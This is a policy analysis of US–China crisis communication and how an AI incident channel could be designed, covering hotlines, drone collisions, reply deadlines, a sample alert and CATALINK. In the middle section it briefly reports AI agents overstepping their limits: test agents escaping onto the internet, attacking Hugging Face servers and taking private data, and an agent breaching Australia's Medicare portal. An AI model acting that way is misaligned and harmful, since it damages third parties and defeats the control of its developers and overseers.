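1. In the first hour, the ambassador could call the foreign ministry, the natural contact when the ship is a civilian one. But American officials would still believe the intelligence report, so they would be defending the boarding.
2. If a Chinese warship was nearby, the Pentagon would also want the Defense Telephone Link, to explain that the boarding was not the start of an attack. The existing military contacts fit this case poorly. US Central Command runs operations in the Middle East, while the 2024 call between regional commanders involved Indo-Pacific Command and China's Southern Theater Command.
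3. Once somebody had traced the mistake to the chatbot, the Treasury could explain it through the AI incident channel. Whether the channel covers such a case is unclear. An American model was involved, as in Bessent's description of an incident, but it had not escaped or attacked anything. It had given an analyst a wrong answer.

An American official might say at noon that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, then contradict that the next morning by saying a chatbot had made a mistake. Saying at the start that the intelligence was still under review would be much safer.

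Jiang has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI system's action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. If troops carried out a boarding because of a chatbot's false report, Beijing would probably see the chatbot as an excuse, at least at first. The boarding would have been deliberate and authorized, because people had chosen to trust the report and send the troops.

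China also remembers a similar case from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients, but Washington declined to apologize. Many people in Beijing would see a second false accusation against a Chinese ship, this time with troops on deck, as part of a pattern.

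The United States would also struggle to prove that the mistake was real. The best evidence would be the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, but it contained signals intelligence, so showing it to Chinese officials could reveal which communications the United States was intercepting. A prompt apology and compensation for the owner might persuade Beijing more than a technical account it couldn't check.

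China's muted public response to the real episode is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a boarding, because nobody had boarded the ship and Xi was about to visit Washington. When reporters asked about the CNN story, a foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about it, according to Huxiu.

The moral hazard argument still applies to some extent, even though the ship was far from the Chinese coast. A convenient way to explain a mistaken boarding makes it less risky to board on thin evidence. In this case, the Chinese preference for preventing crises over managing them is plainly right. Schuler notes a CNN report that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. Requiring a second analyst to check the original intelligence before anyone launches an aircraft would have done more good than a hotline, and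 it needs no Chinese agreement.

### When a company's AI crosses the border

When a commercial AI agent breaks into foreign computers, no patrol or disputed waters are involved. Huxiu reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got onto the internet, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained private data. A similar accident could involve a developer and a victim from rival countries, such as a Chinese company's agents attacking an American hospital.

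A warning about a runaway AI agent protects whichever country receives it, and each government can expect to be the recipient some of the time. The argument over surveillance flights lacks that symmetry. A call between governments wouldn't protect an AI company from its customers, courts or regulators, so any moral hazard, in which companies test less carefully because they expect diplomats to smooth things over, would be faint.

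Warnings can come too late even when governments answer their hotlines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Unanswered hotlines did not cause this delay, since Australia is a close American ally and can reach Washington at any hour. A warning has to travel from the company to its own government, then to the foreign government, and then to whoever runs the damaged system. The US–China channel covers only the second step, so if a company takes three months to report an incident, a faster hotline would save perhaps a day.

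The two governments could also disagree over what to report. Huxiu argues that Beijing fears a definition of reportable incidents written by one side, and compares such a channel to a rope that the other side can pull whenever it likes. A Chinese official might worry about having to explain every misbehaving program on a server in Shenzhen while Washington decided for itself which American incidents were serious. The objection is reasonable, but giving both sides the same obligations could largely meet it.

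AI in military networks is a harder case. Jiang's hotline is for exchanges in which one country's defensive AI responds to something suspicious and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. It would not benefit surveillance planes, and it matters that a Chinese scholar proposed it. But using it might require the PLA to admit that it had an AI system in a particular network. A government could also order an attack and then use the hotline to claim it was a malfunction. And the hotline might be too slow, because the exchange could be over in minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, expects Chinese officials to wait for a decision from the top that "may take days if not longer".

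### How hard the objection hits

The ratings below are analysis. Neither government has published a view on most of these proposals, and Chinese officials might judge them differently.

| Proposal | Makes US operations near China safer? | Exposes PLA capabilities? | Force of the moral hazard argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules for uncrewed craft | Yes | A little | Hard |
| Alerts about accidents with military drones | Yes | Yes, if the drone is Chinese | Hard |
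| Signals that a craft is out of control | Somewhat | Somewhat | Weak |
| Notice of AI tests | Hardly | Yes, unless limited to open seas and skies | Weak |
| Exchanges on testing standards | Only indirectly | Yes, beyond general procedures | Weak |
| Alerts about military AI in computer networks | No | Yes | Not at all |
| Off-limits areas near China | No, it would restrict them | A little | Not at all |
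| Alerts about runaway civilian agents | No | Very little | Not at all |

The two objections tend to apply to different proposals. Encounter rules would protect American patrols while revealing little about Chinese software. A serious exchange on testing would reveal much more about the software but do little to protect patrols. An American negotiator who attributes every Chinese refusal to the seat-belt argument might therefore offer to move a surveillance route when the PLA was actually worried about its test data.

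Only the last two proposals in the table largely avoid both objections. Off-limits areas would require Washington to give up freedom of operation that it has defended for decades. Alerts about civilian agents would require very little of either side, but they would not help if a drone hit a patrol ship.

The PLA might be more willing to accept encounter rules as part of a trade. American drones could stay farther from the Chinese coast in return for a promise that Chinese ships would not seize or ram them. The PLA could then no longer object that the rules made American patrols safer and gave China nothing in return, but the Pentagon would have to give up some surveillance before it knew whether China would keep its promise.

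## How could an AI incident channel be designed so that calls are answered?

Nearly eight weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel, EconoTimes found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff it. The channel's rules may therefore still be open, and good ones could help Beijing respond sooner in some cases. A government can confirm that it received a message before it has agreed on a position, and an officer who is afraid to speak can use wording his leaders approved beforehand. But no rule would have made Wei Fenghe take the call in February 2023, because Beijing had already decided to refuse it.

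### Slow agreement: ask for a receipt first

An AI incident channel should start with text and leave calls for later. Chinese leaders tend to stay silent until they agree on what happened and who is to blame. They can receive a written alert during that time, whereas a phone call requires a particular official to speak for the government on the spot.

The rules could require a receipt within 30 minutes, a first reply within six hours and a full reply within 24 hours. The exact figures matter less than what each message has to contain. In 2001 Beijing took 10 to 12 hours to hold a first meeting, with five conflicting reports in hand, so nobody should expect the first reply to explain the cause. It could cover injuries, whether anyone needs help and when to expect the next message. Even the full reply could say that the investigation continues.

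Written messages have worked between the two governments before. In 2001 Vice Premier Qian Qichen wouldn't come to the phone, but he answered Colin Powell's letter within two days. A two-day wait is too long after a drone accident, but the exchange suggests that a Chinese official may accept a written message when he won't take a call.

The two militaries don't appear to have tried a receipt that admits nothing, but similar rules exist elsewhere. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. The EU code is too new to have much of a record. The aviation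 rule is well established, but civil aviation authorities rarely suspect each other of an attack.

A receipt would also help a little when one side deliberately doesn't answer. If Lloyd Austin had been able to send his points in writing in 2023, Wei could have refused to talk as a protest and still read them.

Text is also easier to authenticate than voice. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted, warns of deepfakes that can hold a conversation. The two sides could verify written alerts with codes exchanged in advance.

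### When to send an alert

Proof of harm would often come too late, so Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should immediately trigger an international response, including the theft of a model's weights (the files that make it work) and a developer losing control of a system. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. They tested their eight criteria on ten incidents and found that five warranted international coordination and two warranted an alert. They discarded three, including one about military AI targeting, because existing regulations exclude military systems.

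In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose defining an incident, for the US–China channel, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". An American drone that dents a Chinese patrol ship might not qualify, since the damage could require only one repair crew.

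Designers who borrowed either approach could therefore leave out the kind of accident most likely to involve the PLA. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting the Defense Telephone Link and the maritime talks to handle AI accidents in the physical world. A simple rule would be to use the military route whenever an uncrewed craft unintentionally moves within an agreed distance of the other side's forces. The Americans could then send a warning before the craft hit anything.

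### Lack of authority: approve the words in advance

According to Morris and Marcrum, the PLA can communicate in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have vetted its talking points. Leaders could approve some messages months before a crisis. A duty officer would then have a short list of permitted messages, which might confirm receipt, report injuries, accept or decline help with a search, or give the time of the next reply. The officer would not be allowed to discuss fault.

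China already delegates more than this to its commanders on the Indian border, whose hotlines work even though they haven't ended the confrontations. There is no public sign that the PLA has given anyone similar powers to deal with Americans. But the Quincy Institute manual mentions reports that the Chinese system now emphasizes early contact at several levels and standardized procedures, and a list of approved messages would fit that approach.

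The channel also needs an officer on duty at all hours. Michael Swaine suggests a link staffed around the clock between the US Indo-Pacific Command and the operations department of the PLA's Joint Staff. A line to the Southern Theater Command would reach people closer to an accident near Hainan. Neither link exists. The nearest precedents are Admiral Paparo's single call with General Wu in 2024 and the Vietnamese navy's line to the Southern Theater Command, which has had no publicly known test.

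China Brief suggests bringing in PLA political commissars, the party's representatives in military units, but doesn't explain how. A commissar could sign the duty officer's list of permitted messages in advance, so that the officer could show that the party had authorized him to answer. Requiring a commissar's approval for each message would be a mistake, because it would add another person who might be afraid to sign. Advance sign-off would be new between the two militaries, and Xi's purges make it hard to predict how a commissar would behave.

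Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI developers, could run the American end of a civilian channel, while China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator could run the other. They point to the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which a State Department official directs, traditionally with an active-duty military officer as deputy. Their AI version would replace the officer with a technical expert. That makes sense for a runaway commercial model, but a drone accident would require a military officer at both ends.

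### Moral hazard: add prevention or leave out patrols

Beijing has less reason to see a channel as protection for American patrols if using it also leads to a discussion of the patrols. Swaine's two-tier structure would allow this because a lower group would work on defusing incidents while an upper group discussed the policies behind them.

If the lower group had to pass every alert to the upper group within a month, officials could discuss the causes of an incident there. After a drone accident, for example, Chinese officials could ask why the drone was there, and American officials could ask why the patrol ship had come so close. This would give Beijing a chance to discuss prevention without requiring duty officers to settle these questions during the emergency.

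The two countries have never tried this structure, and Swaine expects it to be difficult and slow to create. The maritime talks are a discouraging precedent, because they put both subjects into one meeting and the two sides have quarreled over the agenda for years. Separate groups might avoid that fight, though Beijing could still suspend both.

The alternative is to confine the channel to incidents unrelated to patrols. Karson and Koh favor a narrow scope, and there is some Chinese interest too, with Tsinghua CISS suggesting that the renewed dialogue could treat malfunctions of advanced AI as a category of shared risk. According to RSIS, the two governments set up a narrow technical hotline in 2015 for problems in orbit, though the RSIS paper doesn't describe how either side has used it. A narrow channel would be the easiest to keep open, but it would leave the drone accident to the old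 military links.

### A sample alert

Suppose an American surveillance drone under AI control strays from its route at night and hits a Chinese patrol ship 70 nautical miles off Hainan at 1:14 a.m. Beijing time. The Pentagon could send this by the military route and copy it, word for word, to the AI channel:

> **AI incident alert 1, sent 01:40 Beijing time**<br>
> **Event:** At 01:06 an uncrewed US aircraft stopped following its operators' commands. We lost contact at 01:14 and believe it struck a Chinese ship.<br>
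> **Intent:** No US commander ordered the aircraft to approach or strike the ship. We do not yet know the cause.<br>
> **Danger:** The aircraft carried no weapons. Its batteries may burn, so please keep crew away from the wreckage.<br>
> **Our actions:** We are recalling similar aircraft in the area. We are not sending ships or aircraft to the scene. We can help search for missing people if you ask.<br>
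> **Request:** Please confirm receipt and tell us if anyone is hurt. We will write again at 04:40, even if we have no news.<br>
> **Reservation:** This message admits no fault. Confirming receipt does not mean accepting our account or our view of where US aircraft may fly.

The next 24 hours could go as follows.

| Beijing time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| By 02:10 | Waits | The duty officer returns the alert's number and the time it arrived, and nothing else |
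| 04:40 | Reports that the other drones have landed and the cause is still unknown | Need not reply |
| By 07:40 | Waits | Reports two injured sailors, declines help and objects to the flight |
| Around noon | Expresses regret for the injuries and gives the time of the last command | Protests publicly |
| By 01:40 the next day | Separates what it has established from what it hasn't, and proposes a technical meeting | Gives its own account, says whom it holds responsible, and accepts or declines the meeting |

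Neither side has to concede anything in these messages. The Americans can express regret for the injuries without accepting blame, as Joseph Prueher did in his 2001 letter, and the Chinese can hold Washington fully responsible and still report their sailors' condition. China's public protest at noon wouldn't mean that the channel had failed, but it would be more worrying if the written replies also stopped.

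In Swaine's simulations, Chinese players have distinguished between letting foreigners search for missing people and letting them recover a craft from waters that China considers its own, so in the alert the Americans offer help but don't ask for the wreck. Chinese leaders also tend to find the movements of American forces more credible than diplomatic messages, so a destroyer racing toward the scene would undo the alert's effect, even if it was only going to help.

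The claim that a collision was unintentional is the hardest part of an alert to believe. After the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese officers may assume that any American report of a technical failure is false, and a government could indeed send such an alert to cover a real attack. The PLA therefore shouldn't have to lower its guard in return for an alert. The aim is to persuade it to wait a few hours before deciding what the collision meant.

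If Chinese sailors died, Xi would probably take charge and the six-hour reply might not come. The Americans should still send updates at the times they had promised. If a Chinese drone hit an American ship, the PLA could use the same form without describing its software. The PLA is probably too secretive to share much more than the form asks for.

### CATALINK, test messages and trusted intermediaries

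The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has designed a text-based hotline for leaders of nuclear-armed states. It is called CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes three parts:

- The Puck is a simple, secure device for sending text messages within minutes.
- The Broker is an interface that chooses each message's path through the network.
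- The ROCCS is a permanently active global mesh network, meaning that messages can hop between many relay points. It uses several frequencies, and its designers want it to keep working even if power grids fail.

CATALINK uses open-source technology, so Chinese engineers could inspect it rather than take an American system on trust. The Institute for Security and Technology wants it to supplement existing hotlines. In a joint statement, the institute and the European Leadership Network called the project ready for evaluation by nuclear-armed states. But the institute's *About CATALINK* still describes what the system would do "if implemented", so there is no record of how it performs in a crisis.

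CATALINK would be valuable if an AI-driven cyberattack knocked out ordinary communications. Because it wouldn't change who is allowed to reply, it would do less to prevent failures like those of 2001 and 2023, when messages could get through but the Chinese side chose not to talk or wasn't ready to.

Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel "warm". The two militaries have tried something similar on the Defense Telephone Link, with mixed results. Chinese staff answered test calls, but when the subject was sensitive they promised to call back and didn't. These tests showed that the line worked and was staffed. A more useful test would be a quarterly drill with an invented accident, in which the Chinese side had to get all the approvals a real accident would require before sending its first reply. Shoker and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises, partly because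 hotlines may work only if both sides have similar ideas about the risks.

If calls on the official channel go unanswered, a former official may still get through. Swaine proposes a "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two people on each side, ideally former officials with close ties to their governments, get to know each other and can speak frankly without committing anyone. During a crisis, they could explain what a signal meant. He writes that such a channel existed in the past and significantly improved communication during periods of tension, but that none exists today.

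Prueher improvised something similar in 2001 through two well-connected acquaintances. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger also went to Beijing in 1989, at China's invitation, to help repair relations after the Tiananmen crackdown. Analysts told the South China Morning Post's Shi Jiangtao that such unofficial dialogues are losing their value because the two countries no longer have a shared rival. The purges add another difficulty, since a Chinese intermediary is useful only while the leadership trusts him, and the Americans may not find out when he loses that trust.

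### Would another line help?

Morris and Marcrum argued in 2022 that another hotline would give "false hope". They say Beijing uses these links to signal resolve, assign blame and stall until it has the most leverage. They quote the PLA's 2020 textbook, which tells officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". A military that follows this advice could answer every alert on time and reveal nothing. They add that the Defense Telephone Link apparently went unused when China took an American underwater drone in 2016. China returned the drone within five days anyway, so this case is as much evidence that the line was unnecessary as that it was useless.

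The warning applies most strongly to a new phone line to a minister. Fixed reply times wouldn't stop the PLA from stalling, but they would make stalling easier to recognize. A written alert can also help without a reply, because a patrol ship's captain may learn from it that a drone was unarmed.

Kevin Chen of RSIS argues that trust has to come first, and would build it through unofficial and semi-official meetings where officers can compare terminology and get to know each other. He would keep the hotline for true emergencies so that Beijing stops seeing it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". His example of a successful call is the one between Mark Milley and Li Zuocheng in January 2021. But trust was very low at the time, and the PLA asked for the call because it was worried. Indian and Chinese commanders also use their hotlines despite having little trust in each other.

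Unofficial meetings also have limits. CSIS's *Don’t Blink* cites Swaine's point that participants in such meetings have already agreed on many possible crisis mechanisms. His own guidelines for handling a crisis are one example. Officials have raised many of the guidelines in the US–China Crisis Communication Working Group, but the two governments haven't reached a final agreement on them.

Several writers in 2026 argued the opposite, that Washington and Beijing should start talking regularly before they trust each other. Kelly and colleagues say in their title that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their own quiet work in Shanghai and Beijing, testing frameworks and building relationships, as the kind of foundation serious dialogue requires. Godek and Elmgren think the two governments can sustain a dialogue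 if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it.

The evidence for habit is mixed. Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as their model, which have lasted since 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 in anger over Taiwan. Habit probably helps most with the duty desk. Staff who exchange messages every week will know the forms, the translations and each other's names, and will notice sooner if something is wrong. Habit is unlikely to stop Xi from refusing a call in order to make a point. Chen's advice can therefore apply to ministers and presidents, who would call rarely, while their staffs write to each other regularly.

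### What Washington can do alone

American officials can change how they interpret silence on the first day. Their experience with the Soviet hotline may have taught them to expect a swift reply to any urgent message, according to War on the Rocks. Swaine advises them not to assume that early silence is hostile, and warns against pushing for a presidential call too soon. For the first 24 hours, Washington could treat silence as a sign that Beijing hasn't decided, unless Chinese forces' actions suggest otherwise. It also shouldn't treat silence as permission to carry on.

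Restraint with ships has had some success. When the United States withdrew the three destroyers in 2001, Beijing's press welcomed the move and the two sides began exchanging drafts of a letter within days, although the withdrawal didn't free the crew.

Washington also needs to decide who would write the alert, and it can make such internal arrangements without China's consent. The Asia Society lists nine American agencies with some role in advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for talks with China on reducing the risks. Morris and Marcrum have doubts about hotlines, but they want a clear chain of command, named contacts across the government, and rehearsed public statements. Swaine would add a standing group of trained crisis advisers who would report to the national security adviser in an emergency.

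The United States could even announce that it will send alerts whether or not China does. Stokes (2026), writing for CNAS, argues that good-faith talks on military AI would improve Washington's reputation even if Beijing withdrew. One-sided alerts might have the same effect, but the United States would reveal some of its failures to the PLA and learn nothing in return.

The Pentagon could begin by running the drone accident as a drill. In the example above, it sends the alert 26 minutes after the collision. To do that, operators have to report an embarrassing loss at once, and someone has to be willing to approve a message to China in the middle of the night. If approval takes ten hours, the delay will be as long as Beijing's was in 2001.
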